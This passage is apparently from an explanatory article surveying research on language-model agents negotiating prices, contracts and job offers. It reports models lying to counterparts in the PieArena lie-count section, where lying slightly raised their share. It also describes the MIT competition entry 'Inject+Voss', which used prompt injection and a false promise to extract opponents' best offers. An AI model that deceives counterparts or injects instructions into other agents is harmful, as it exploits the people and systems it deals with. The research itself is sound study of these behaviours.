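The discount factors in the experiment ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the extra rounds reduced the value of a deal. After discounting, the models kept 66 percent of the possible surplus, compared with 96 percent in equilibrium. A real company would lose far less to delay, because two programs can finish a round in seconds. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test.

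The weakest models also accepted contracts that would lose them money, although every prompt told them to refuse such contracts. One side did so in 19.2 percent of negotiations in the weakest tier, 0.6 percent in the middle tier and none in the strongest. Most of these were failures of arithmetic or of checking. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Buyers have a harder calculation than sellers, who need to check whether the payment covers their costs. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which don't reason before they answer, made loss-making deals 36 and 20 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same tier but does reason first, made them 2.9 percent of the time.

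### Good buyers can be poor sellers

Liang and Xu found that, in self-play, buyers took an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The order was the same when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't fully explain the differences.

A high buyer's share in self-play could mean that the model is a tough buyer or that it is a soft seller. The researchers separated the two by pairing the strongest models of the three providers. Combining those results with the self-play results gives the buyer's share for every pairing:

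| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was a tough buyer and a soft seller. It took a larger share of the surplus from each of the three sellers than the other buyers did, and all three buyers did best when they bought from it. As a buyer, it took 91 percent in self-play but about 60 percent against other providers' models. A company that chose it for its self-play result would therefore be disappointed, and would do much worse if it also used the model to sell. Averaged over both roles against the other two providers' models, Gemini 3 Pro took 57 percent of the surplus, GPT-5.2 49 percent and Qwen3-Max 44 percent.

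The recorded reasoning gives some idea of why. Gemini 3 Pro typically opened by claiming 82 to 92 percent of the surplus. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its costs without considering how much the buyer stood to gain.

### Writing patience into a prompt

The prompts gave both sides' discount factors to both agents. In Rubinstein's game, these numbers largely determine the split. They mattered here too, but much less than they should have:

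| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than equilibrium play would. The patient side therefore got much less than its bargaining position allowed, and the impatient side got more than a strong optimizer would have conceded.

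In Liang and Xu's calculation, four factors together explain only 15 percent of the total variation in the buyer's share, and they attribute 90 percent of that explained variation to patience. The provider isn't one of the four factors.

A company that delegates its bargaining to a language model can put any discount factor in the prompt, whatever its real one is. Liang and Xu tested whether misstating the factor helps by varying one side's stated factor while keeping the other's at 0.9. When the company's real factor was 0.9, stating it truthfully was best on average for sellers with all nine models, but five of the nine did better as buyers with a lower one in the prompt. When the real factor was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers with 0.9 in the prompt.

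That last result fits Rubinstein's theory, in which a more patient bargainer gets more. However, both agents received the stated factors as facts. In a real negotiation, the other side would hear only a claim of patience and could dismiss it as a bluff, unless the company made a commitment the other side could check.

### Do better models bargain better?

Shah and colleagues conclude that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models, but Liang and Xu found that their strongest tier of models realized 98.9 percent of the possible surplus and the weakest 91.0 percent. These results are easier to reconcile than they look.

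One reason is that the studies tested different ranges of models. Shah and colleagues compared four small models from 2024 and 2025. Liang and Xu tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max at the top of the range, and the least efficient was GPT-4o-mini, one of the four in Shah and colleagues' comparison. A comparison among small models can easily miss an improvement that appears over the wider range.

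The two studies also measured different things. In the house sale, any price between the seller's and buyer's limits creates the same $10,000 surplus, so a better model can't create more. It can't win more in self-play either, because any gain for its seller is a loss for its buyer. The main measure of success is therefore resemblance to people. In the supply contract, a model that calculates better can choose a better quantity and avoid losses.

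Even there, the advantage depends on whether one discounts the surplus for delay. The strongest tier took 3.25 rounds and the weakest 2.75, and both kept about 65 percent of the possible surplus after discounting. Qwen3-Max was the slowest, at 3.75 rounds, and kept 98.7 percent before discounting and 50.8 percent after.

Testing whether a better model wins a larger share requires pairing it with a different model. GPT-5.2 took 52 percent of the surplus when it bought from the weaker GPT-5-mini, and left the buyer only 35 percent when it sold to GPT-5-mini. It also held out about 0.4 rounds longer as a seller, and earned $931 per contract compared with GPT-5-mini's $680. Across providers, a model's habits could outweigh its general ability, as the Qwen results show.

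In Zhang and colleagues' TERMS-Bench tests, all 13 models haggled with the same simulated opponent. With failed talks counted as zero, GPT-4o-mini took 19 percent of the available surplus, GPT-5.4 took 53 percent, GPT-5.5 took 61 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 took 69 percent. GPT-4o-mini did worse than all three fixed concession rules tested. Among the stronger models, newer or larger models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 took 66 percent, slightly less than Opus 4.6, and Google's comparatively small Gemma-4-31B took 64 percent, more than GPT-5.5.

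To find the cause of each model's shortfall, the researchers also gave it the opponent's secret limit, urgency and attitude. With this information, Claude Opus 4.7 did at least as well as the near-ideal strategy, but 98 percent of GPT-4o-mini's shortfall remained. GPT-4o-mini evidently couldn't use the other side's weakness even when given the details. The differences are large enough to matter to a business. In 192 simulated purchasing decisions that included other business costs, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, while the best fixed rule earned $48,776.

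### Generous models and demanding Bayesians

A negotiator who asks for more risks a refusal, but doesn't always lose much if refused. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people, two language models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and specially programmed agents in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colors. If A values a blue chip at 20 cents and B values it at 90 cents, B can buy it for a green chip, which gains A 30 cents and B 40 cents. The players take turns proposing a total of nine swaps, which the others accept or refuse. The people played two games and could keep their gains from one of them as real money.

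The programmed agents were Bayesian, meaning they kept a probability for each set of values the others might have and revised it after every response. Each proposed the swap with the highest expected gain for itself, the same calculation the bicycle seller makes before her last offer. If the others refused a swap, the agent ruled out every set of values under which they would have accepted.

In versions of the game with two to four colors, groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent of the possible gains. In the three-color version, people achieved 59 percent and GPT-4o 62 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 percent across the three versions.

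People and GPT-4o did about equally well, but they traded differently. People tended to propose swaps of roughly equal numbers of chips. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. The other players, which were copies of the same model, usually accepted. The early swaps GPT-4o proposed and accepted also left it without the chips it needed for better swaps later.

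The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the others often refused. With each refusal, the proposer lost one turn and learned something about the others' values. Bayesian responders also accept any swap that leaves them better off, however lopsided, so they never refuse a demanding proposal out of resentment.

The ultimatum game suggests that people would probably be less forgiving. Each kind of player played only against its own kind, and the percentages are group totals. They show that demanding agents can create a lot of surplus together, but not that a Bayesian agent would beat a person. We also don't know how the generous models would have done against the Bayesian agents, although an agent that offers five chips for one is easy to exploit.

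### Adjusting Rubinstein's formula to real opponents

An agent that negotiates with strangers can't assume they will play the equilibrium. In the 2026 GLEE Competition, agents played people, language-model agents and the organizers' own programs. One of the games closely resembles Rubinstein's bargaining game. An agent's score depends on how its payoff ranks among those of earlier players in the same position.

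Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, describe an entry that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. The agent calculates its equilibrium share and then adjusts it to what past players have earned. For a pot of $100, it lowers any equilibrium share above $70 to $70. It demands more than $70 only if past players in its position have earned more, and it never demands more than $80. The upper limit on its demands is always at least $52, even when the opponent will make the last offer and the agent's equilibrium share is therefore less than $40.

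To test the adjustments, Srivastava and Aqlan replayed 4,000 games for each of three periods, using a statistical model to fill in responses missing from the records. An agent that relied on the equilibrium alone ranked about 25 percentile points lower than the adjusted agent and failed to reach a deal in about a third of the replays, while the adjusted agent almost never failed. The gap in rank was smaller, 5 to 8 points, in games where the records determined every response. An agent that proposed and accepted only even splits also did worse, by about 14 points overall.

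The opponents' behavior explains why the formula failed. As in the supply contracts, patience affected what they would accept, but less than theory predicts. In one typical setting, where the agent's discount factor was 0.95, opponents whose money kept its full value accepted about 51 percent of the pot, and those whose money lost a fifth of its value each round accepted about 28 percent. In Rubinstein's game without a deadline, those shares would be 100 and 17 percent.

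Opponents were also much more likely to accept an exactly even split. In one group of games, they accepted 83 percent of opening offers of half the pot, but only 61 percent of offers of 48 percent. Conceding the last 2 percent therefore led to many quick agreements, but it didn't improve the agent's results overall. Over 45 hours of live play, a version of the agent that always opened with an even split and accepted low offers early on ranked about 2 percentile points lower than the normal one.

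*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent that calculates its offers from game theory and has a language model write the messages. The agent keeps its share between 30 and 70 percent because Rubinstein's formula can give it the whole pot or nothing when a discount factor is close to 1.

Arnold's agent also tried to infer the opponent's patience from its demands. At first, a single high demand could raise its estimate of the opponent's discount factor from 0.82 to 0.92. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, that lowers the share it should propose for itself from about 69 to 47 percent. Any opponent could therefore have won a large concession by bluffing with a high opening demand, so Arnold made the agent revise its estimates more cautiously. In simulations against 11 kinds of opponent, however, the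 agent bargained about as well without these estimates.

Srivastava and Aqlan's entry placed 26th of 71 ranked accounts and Arnold's placed 55th of 198 teams, though the two rankings counted entrants differently. Their results are better evidence against blindly playing the equilibrium than for replacing language models with formulas.

### When the models know each other's values

Much haggling exists because each side hides its limits. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied how much language models knew about each other's limits. They told ten models, including several from late 2026, to maximize their own gains. In one game, a buyer and a seller alternated price offers for two, four or six messages. Depending on the condition, each agent knew only its own value, its own value and that a deal was possible, or both values exactly. The last message could only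 accept or refuse, and delay didn't reduce the gains from a deal.

Whoever starts also makes the last offer in all these games. If both values are known, a strong optimizer in that position can wait until the last offer and leave the other side almost nothing. GPT-5.1 came close to doing this in the two-message game, which is an ultimatum game. With both values known, its sellers took 97 percent of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4 percent when they received it. These splits are far more extreme than the offers of around 40 percent that older models made when they played ordinary people. When the agents knew only that a deal was possible, GPT-5.1's sellers took 69 percent when they made the offer and 27 percent when they received it.

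In six-message games with both values known, GPT-5.1 often waited, making its last possible offer in 57 percent of the negotiations. About three-quarters of those offers demanded more than its previous one. Grok 4.7's sellers still took 99 percent when they went first. But several other models moved toward a compromise. Erdogan and colleagues score the evenness of a deal as four times the product of the two shares, so an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. Completed deals with GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.06 in two-message games and 0.83 in six-message games. With Claude Opus 5.5, the averages were 0.24 and 0.92.

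The starting side's position was as strong as before, so the equilibrium doesn't explain this change. In the two-message games, copies of these models had accepted very uneven deals. If the starting side had waited, it probably could have got such a deal again, though it would have risked a refusal. The model in the stronger position therefore seems to have given up too much, judged by its own stated goal.

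Knowing more about the other side could make agreement more likely but the terms more lopsided. In four-message games, GPT-5.1 agreed 70 percent of the time when it knew only that a deal was possible and 93 percent when it knew both sides' values. The average evenness score of its deals fell from 0.84 (equivalent to a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (a 94–6 split).

In another game, two agents traded two goods, and the total surplus depended on the quantities they exchanged. Claude Sonnet 5 realized 72 percent of the possible gains when it knew only which good the other side preferred, and 86 percent when it knew the exact values. With the exact values, GPT-5.1 fell from 97 to 88 percent and GPT-6 Sol from 98 to 91 percent. Models that knew the exact values often made counteroffers that reduced the other side's gain by more than they increased their own. GPT-5.1 described one of its counteroffers as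 "more balanced", although the offer raised GPT-5.1's share from 27 to 93 percent. The other agent objected, and they agreed on a more even split.

Claude Sonnet 5 had more to gain from the information because it made more basic mistakes without it. In the price negotiations, it tried to accept a deal worse than walking away 8.9 percent of the time when given only its own value, and never when given both values. Recent models can therefore still capitulate.

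Full information did the most harm in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price. Claude Opus 5.5 realized 95 percent of the possible gains when the agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, and 64 percent when they knew all the values. With full information, sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so more of the offers fell below the asking prices. The rules allowed no second offer, so the agents could not complete those sales by conceding.

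## Job offers: compromise by trading across several issues

A job offer covers salary, start date, location, vacation and bonus. A recruiter and a candidate rarely care about all of these equally, so they can trade one for another, as the bicycle seller did by agreeing to deliver in return for a higher price.

### A salary and a start date

Suppose a recruiter and a candidate still have to agree on a salary between $100,000 and $120,000 and a start date between June 1 and September 1. The candidate has debts and cares mostly about the salary. The recruiter has a generous budget but needs somebody for a project in June.

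Business schools often express such preferences as points. Here the candidate gets up to 80 points for a high salary and up to 20 for a late start. The recruiter gets up to 20 points for a low salary and up to 80 for an early start. Points rise evenly between the worst and best outcomes on each issue, and both sides get zero if they fail to agree.

| Agreement | Candidate | Recruiter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
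| $110,000, mid-July | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| $120,000, June 1 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| $110,000, June 1 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| $100,000, September 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Splitting both issues down the middle leaves each side 30 points worse off than the trade in the second row. The recruiter saves $10,000 it doesn't much need but loses six weeks of the project. The candidate loses half of the possible raise in return for a few free weeks.

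The trade is harder to find when each side knows only its own points. If the candidate admits that a June start would lose them few points, the recruiter may take June 1 for granted and then propose splitting the salary. The candidate would then get only 40 points (third row), less than from splitting everything. The candidate therefore has a reason to pretend that the start date matters a lot and ask for more salary in return for giving it up. If both sides pretend to care equally about both issues, they may well split both.

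Most multi-issue negotiations combine trading with ordinary haggling. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. One values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at nothing. The other values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. They can trade so that the first gets the books and the second gets the hat, but each ball is worth the same to both, so they can only haggle over the balls. Job exercises like the one in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) also include issues on which both sides want the same thing and only need to notice that they agree.

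People can also trade when they have different beliefs about what will happen. Suppose an inventor thinks a regulator is 80 percent likely to approve a new device, while the company licensing it thinks the chance is 20 percent. The inventor values a $10 million bonus payable on approval at $8 million, while the company expects it to cost $2 million. Both would therefore prefer a deal that replaces some of the upfront payment with the bonus.

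### How much value people and models find

Zhu and colleagues included a licensing case of this kind in PieArena, along with two job offers and some price negotiations, all adapted from business-school courses. In the job cases, the two sides have up to six rounds of conversation to settle the salary, bonus, start date, location, assignment and benefits. The researchers measure how much value an agreement creates by dividing both sides' combined gains by the largest total any agreement could produce. The midpoint deal in the table above would score 100/160, or 0.63.

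Of the 149 models that had always walked away from the impossible property sale, only 20 completed a job negotiation properly in all six attempts. An attempt counted only if both sides recorded identical terms, followed rules such as a cap on the bonus, and ended up better off than with their outside options. The researchers then dropped unstable services and near-duplicates and added newer releases, which left 13 models, all from 2025.

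In one job-offer negotiation, 23 pairs of students who had just finished a negotiation course scored 0.874 on average. Each model played both sides of the same negotiation 20 times. GPT-5 (0.960), Gemini 3 Pro (0.953) and Grok-4 (0.943) clearly beat the students. Six models did clearly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 (0.800) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.754), and the other four did not clearly differ from the students. Claude Opus 4.5's scores varied less than any other model's, which suggests that it kept settling for similar deals and missing the same trades.

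These scores don't reveal whether either copy bargained well for itself.

### Against students and against each other

GPT-5 also negotiated with students. In a property sale where only the price was open, it took an average of 60.3 percent of the surplus across 68 completed deals. The students were always the sellers, though, so some of that advantage may have come from the buyer's position.

The other job case was a fairer contest, because students and GPT-5 each played both roles equally often. An instructor had just coached the students in trading across issues, and GPT-5 had some added planning steps. Over 40 completed deals, the students took 53.8 percent of the surplus. The 95 percent confidence interval for their share runs from 44.5 to 62.9 percent, so the true result could be anything from a modest lead for GPT-5 to a large one for the students.

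The researchers then paired every model with every other and estimated a skill score for each. Leaving aside the effects of role and speaking order, the expected share of a model with skill *a* against one with skill *b* is

share = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

In the job case, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest skill at 0.68, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 0.60 and GPT-5 at 0.46. These scores are too close to rank the three models with confidence. The weakest model, o4-mini-high, had a skill of −0.67, so the formula predicts that Claude Opus 4.5 would get about 79 percent of the surplus when negotiating against it.

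Finding a good trade and winning a good share of it are evidently different skills. Claude Opus 4.5 created less value with a copy of itself than pairs of students did, yet it claimed the largest share when negotiating with other models. Grok-4 did better than the students in self-play but ranked ninth for the share it claimed from other models. When price was the only issue, GPT-5 came first and Claude Opus 4.5 came 11th.

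A larger share of a deal doesn't necessarily mean more points, either. In the salary example, a candidate who took 60 percent of a 100-point deal would get 60 points, fewer than the 80 they would get from half of the best deal.

### Conceding without getting anything back

High total value doesn't prove that the two sides traded deliberately. Suppose the candidate accepts a June 1 start only because the recruiter wants it, and the recruiter offers $120,000 only because the candidate wants it. They reach the best deal in the table without bargaining, and two copies of an accommodating model could do the same. But if only the candidate is accommodating, the recruiter can get the early start and still split the difference on salary.

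Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce ran car-sale negotiations that help distinguish trades from one-sided concessions. They gave a ranked list of the other side's preferences to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. In the results for Qwen3-235B below, 0 is the worst contract the rules allowed and 1 is an agent's ideal contract.

| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks that failed |
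|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When the seller learned what the buyer wanted, the seller did worse and the buyer did better. This also happened with DeepSeek-R1, where the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

The informed sellers usually knew what the buyers wanted, but on average they gained nothing by offering it. When the two sides preferred different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its way in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave in on the model or interior didn't get a higher price for it, and the average price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave in.

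In 123 sedan sales, the final price closely followed the first price either agent proposed and was only weakly related to how much each agent cared about price. A strong optimizer that cared little about price would have accepted a worse price in exchange for something it wanted more.

In PieArena, speaking first was a slight disadvantage. When price was the only issue, a model that spoke first against an equally skilled one could expect about 46 percent of the surplus. This is compatible with the finding that opening prices matter a lot, because the first speaker may not name a price, or may name one that is too modest.

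The prompts in the car sales may explain some of the sellers' generosity. Both agents were told that "making a deal is important" and to consider reasonable offers seriously. Failing to agree gave the same payoff as the worst permitted contract, so almost any deal was better than none. However, informed agents were also told never to give up what the other side valued without getting something in return. The Qwen buyers were under the same pressure to agree, but they tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted.

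Measured by the joint value of their deals, the best models of 2025 compromised better than trained students. Even the car deals were fairly efficient. When both sides knew each other's preferences, the average deal was only about 0.05 away from the nearest efficient one, on the scale used in the table. But the Qwen and DeepSeek sellers weren't able to get value in return for their concessions. In PieArena, GPT-5 both created the most value with a copy of itself and ranked among the top three for its share in the job case. It wasn't tested in the car sales, so we don't know whether it would have used a list of the buyer's preferences better than the Qwen and DeepSeek sellers did.

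### What planning steps change

Making models plan might help if they understand the other side but bargain one message at a time. Zhu and colleagues added two private steps before every message. In one, the model updates its notes on past offers and on the other side's apparent priorities and limits. In the other, it sets a goal and chooses tactics for the next message. The table shows the self-play results for four of the models in the job case.

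| Model | Value without planning | Value with planning | Deals in 20 attempts without planning | Deals in 20 attempts with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 19 | 19 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 19 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 19 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 20 | 12 |

Planning significantly improved the deals of six of the 13 models, and with planning, none of the 13 did significantly worse than the students. The strongest models gained little, presumably because their deals had less room for improvement.

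But these averages leave out the attempts that produced no valid deal. If we count those as zero, Claude Opus 4.5 still improves, from 0.76 to 0.90, while Grok-3 falls from 0.81 to 0.72 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.75 to 0.52. Some failures may have been clerical, since a deal counted only if both sides recorded the same terms. The extra text from the planning steps also seems to have confused some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated the value of its own deals correctly 80 percent of the time without the steps and 57 percent with them.

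Two of the published negotiations show how planning can help or backfire. In one, a recruiter offered a salary of $140,000 with a $40,000 bonus, then cut the bonus to $25,000 after the candidate had agreed. The candidate's notes still listed the original offer, so the candidate asked the recruiter to restore it. In the other, a recruiter planned to offer $148,000 and disclose in the same message that it could go up to $150,000, which would give the candidate no reason to accept the lower figure.

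Cosentino and colleagues tried a simpler method, a template in which both agents had to name one thing to concede, one thing to demand in return and a package combining the two before each offer. The template did not bring deals closer to efficiency. Among informed Qwen agents, the average distance from the nearest efficient deal was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it. The share of failed talks rose from 13 to 20 percent, but this is weak evidence of harm because failure rates also differed between experiments under the same conditions. Without the template, talks between uninformed agents failed 13 percent of the time in one experiment and 5 percent in the other.

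One exchange suggests why the template didn't help. The buyer offered a larger down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance for an old car. The seller replied by offering to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller ignored the buyer's. The notes in PieArena carry over from one round to the next, which may be why they worked better, though the two teams also used different models and cases.

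Better planning doesn't give every model a larger share. When all the models in the job case used the planning steps, Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from first place to eighth as several weaker models caught up.

### Whether lying paid

Zhu and colleagues used a language model to count lies. They gave it each conversation and both sides' private instructions, which it treated as the only facts. Inventing a fact to gain leverage counted as a lie, as did misstating one's own limits or alternatives, or a rule of the case. Opinions, arithmetic errors and vague remarks about a tight budget didn't count. The lie rate is the average number of lies per message the negotiator sent.

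| Model | Lies per 100 messages | Average share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 58.2% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 18.2 | 55.3% |
| Grok-3 | 16.1 | 49.7% |

Many of the lies were ordinary bluffs. In a price negotiation, o4-mini-high called $9,500 its true maximum when its limit was $17,000. Others interfered with trading. Gemini 3 Pro, playing a recruiter, told a candidate that the company's lawyers prohibited a temporary posting to another office, although the model's instructions allowed one. If the candidate would have valued the posting more than it cost the company, the lie prevented a trade that could have helped both sides.

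Several models lied far more when price was the only issue. For example, o4-mini-high told 6.4 lies per 100 messages in the multi-issue cases and 46.8 in the price-only ones. The researchers suggest that a negotiator with only a price to discuss has to rely on claims about costs, urgency or rival offers, which the other side can't check.

Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus. Across 3,270 multi-issue deals, a side that told one more lie per message than its opponent took 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus, after adjusting for which models were playing. A gap that large would be unusual. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap between the two sides' lie rates was associated with a gain of 1.9 points.

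Even this small advantage may not come from the lies, because an agent that bargains aggressively in a particular negotiation may both lie more and demand more. The calculation also covers only completed deals, so it leaves out any negotiations that failed because of a lie. In the table, Grok-4.1-Fast told fewer than half as many lies as Gemini 3 Pro and took about the same share, so frequent lying wasn't necessary to get that share.

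A liar in a single negotiation also doesn't have to face the same partner again. A language model rated each negotiator's suitability for repeat business, and the better-rated side tended to take a smaller share. An employer who will work with the new hire for years has more reason to care about that rating than these agents did.

More lying doesn't reliably bring better results in other settings either. In the bidding game of *Evolving Deception* (2026), GPT-5 lied more when it was explicitly allowed to deceive, but it didn't win more often. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training agents for bargaining payoff made them stronger but less honest. Training buyer and seller together favored the seller, and the two sides gained less in total than untrained agents did.

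## Hard or friendly agents: the MIT competition and Anthropic's marketplace

Anyone who delegates a negotiation to an AI agent has to choose a model and tell it how to behave. In a competition at MIT, every agent ran on the same model and only the instructions differed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a marketplace for real goods in which both the models and the instructions varied.

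### A competition between prompts

Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and other researchers held the competition online in February 2025 and published the results in the journal PNAS in 2026. It drew contestants from more than 40 countries and involved over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Each contestant wrote a prompt telling an agent how to negotiate. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the organizers told the model to disregard any prior knowledge of negotiation and follow only the contestant's advice.

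In the first round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles. The organizers scored the agents on how much value they claimed, how much they created with the other side, what impression they left and how few messages they needed.

To compare bargaining styles, the organizers had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for *warmth* (friendliness and empathy) and for *dominance* (assertiveness, for example in opening demands). A prompt can score high or low on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed fairly closely with GPT-4.5's.

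The table shows the average difference in an agent's earnings when its prompt scored 50 points higher for warmth. Agents whose talks failed earned nothing in the two price exercises and 500 points in the two contract exercises.

| Exercise | Talks that ended in a deal | Average earnings, all talks | Difference with 50 more points of warmth, all talks | Same difference, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
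| Table | 75% | $37 | +$6 | −$6 |
| Chair | 68% | $28 | +$3 | −$1 |
| Employment | 69% | 1,634 points | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental | 63% | 1,900 points | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents closed more deals in all four exercises and earned more overall. They earned less per closed deal, though in the chair exercise this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Dominant agents tended to claim more in completed deals, but the evidence is weaker. Agents that scored 50 points higher on dominance averaged about $4 more per chair deal and 28 more points per employment deal, with no clear difference in the other two exercises. When failed talks are included, dominance clearly helped only in the chair exercise. It had no clear effect on the chance of a deal in any exercise, so breakdowns seem to have come more from coldness than from assertiveness.

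### How a smaller share can earn more

A negotiator who takes a smaller share of each deal can earn more overall by making enough extra deals. The percentages and gains in this example are invented. In the chair exercise, the seller could sell to a store for $40 and the buyer could get a similar chair for $120, so they had $80 to divide.

- A cold seller closes 60 percent of its talks and gains $45 per deal. It expects 0.60 × $45 = $27.
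- A warm seller closes 75 percent and gains $40 per deal. It expects 0.75 × $40 = $30.

The warm seller comes out ahead because its talks break down less often, and a seller gains nothing when they do. If a seller whose talks fail can try one more buyer on the same terms, the cold seller closes 84 percent of the time and gains an average of $37.80, while the warm seller closes about 94 percent of the time and averages $37.50. If buyers kept coming and waiting cost nothing, both would eventually sell, and the cold seller would be $5 ahead. The competition offered no second buyer, so it favored agents that avoided breakdowns.

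Curhan mentions another limit in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. A side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side treats it. A strong optimizer would also put up with a rude seller if the price were good enough. In the chair exercise, about a third of the talks failed even though both sides could gain from a deal. Much of the benefit of warmth may therefore come from opponents that would otherwise walk away from deals worth taking. GPT-4o-mini is a weak negotiator by current standards, and the strongest models of late 2026 may not break off talks as often.

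A warm prompt also benefited the opponent more than the agent. In the table exercise, 50 more points of warmth were associated with about $6 more for the agent and $13.50 more for the opponent, and the other exercises had the same pattern. An owner who cares only about their own earnings may still want a warm agent, but it would be a worse choice in a contest where the aim is to finish ahead of the opponent.

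The contestants chose their own prompts, so the competition can't prove that warmth caused the better results. People who wrote warm prompts may also have given their agents better advice in other ways. One prompt that scored zero for both warmth and dominance read "Be the worst negotiator possible", and its failures counted as evidence against coldness. Together, warmth and dominance explained at most 1 percent of the variation in earnings between individual negotiations.

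Many contestants seem to have expected the opposite result. On average, those who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant after seeing how their first agents did.

### What the ruthless agent turned down

One contestant named an agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it that "fairness or perception does not matter—only winning". It scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value.

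In one published negotiation, this agent demanded $150 for the chair. The buyer mistakenly offered $125, more than the $120 it would have paid at the store, but the agent came down only to $140. The buyer then lowered its offer to $120, the agent held out, and the buyer left. The agent's alternative was worth $40, so by refusing $125 it gave up a gain of $85.

"Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt told it to build rapport above all, but also to open with an extreme offer and use anything the other side revealed. It also opened at $150, then lowered its price to $135, $130, $128 and $126. The buyer accepted $126 when the agent added a small cushion. That buyer capitulated too, paying more than the $120 a similar chair cost elsewhere.

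Both sellers opened at the same price, and the friendly one got a better result partly because it kept conceding. Its concessions shrank from $15 to $2, which suggested it was approaching its limit, though its limit was far lower. These two negotiations therefore don't separate the effect of a friendly tone from that of a willingness to concede.

"Mr. Nice Guy", an equally warm agent that scored only 20 for dominance, opened at $100 and sold the chair for $80, which was $46 less than Therapist 2.0 got. That price gave it exactly half of the surplus. A friendly agent can still open with a high demand, and an owner who wants both a deal and a good price may have to ask the agent for both.

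### Preparation and trickery

The overall winner, "NegoMate", wrote out a private analysis before it bargained. Its prompt made it list its goals, rank the issues, set a walk-away point and consider what the other side might want. It earned the most points in the contract exercises and left the second-best impression. Its preparation resembles the planning steps that helped several models in the PieArena job negotiations.

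"Inject+Voss" used *prompt injection*, slipping instructions into a message for another AI system to follow. It asked its opponents to list their next offers, including their best and final one, and told them falsely that it would not see the answers. One buyer listed $100, $110 and $120. Inject+Voss accepted the $120 and took the entire surplus.

The agent ranked second for value claimed but in the bottom 12 percent for the impression it left. The trick works only by exploiting an opponent that follows the other side's instructions, so it is weak evidence of how much a more careful model would concede.

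### A marketplace for employees' belongings

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted goods and haggled in Slack, an office messaging program, without consulting the employees.

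Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same employees and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met and exchanged the goods.

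In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Opus also got better prices. Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the four markets and adjusted for which model was on the other side. The table gives the results, with approximate ranges calculated from Anthropic's estimates and p-values.

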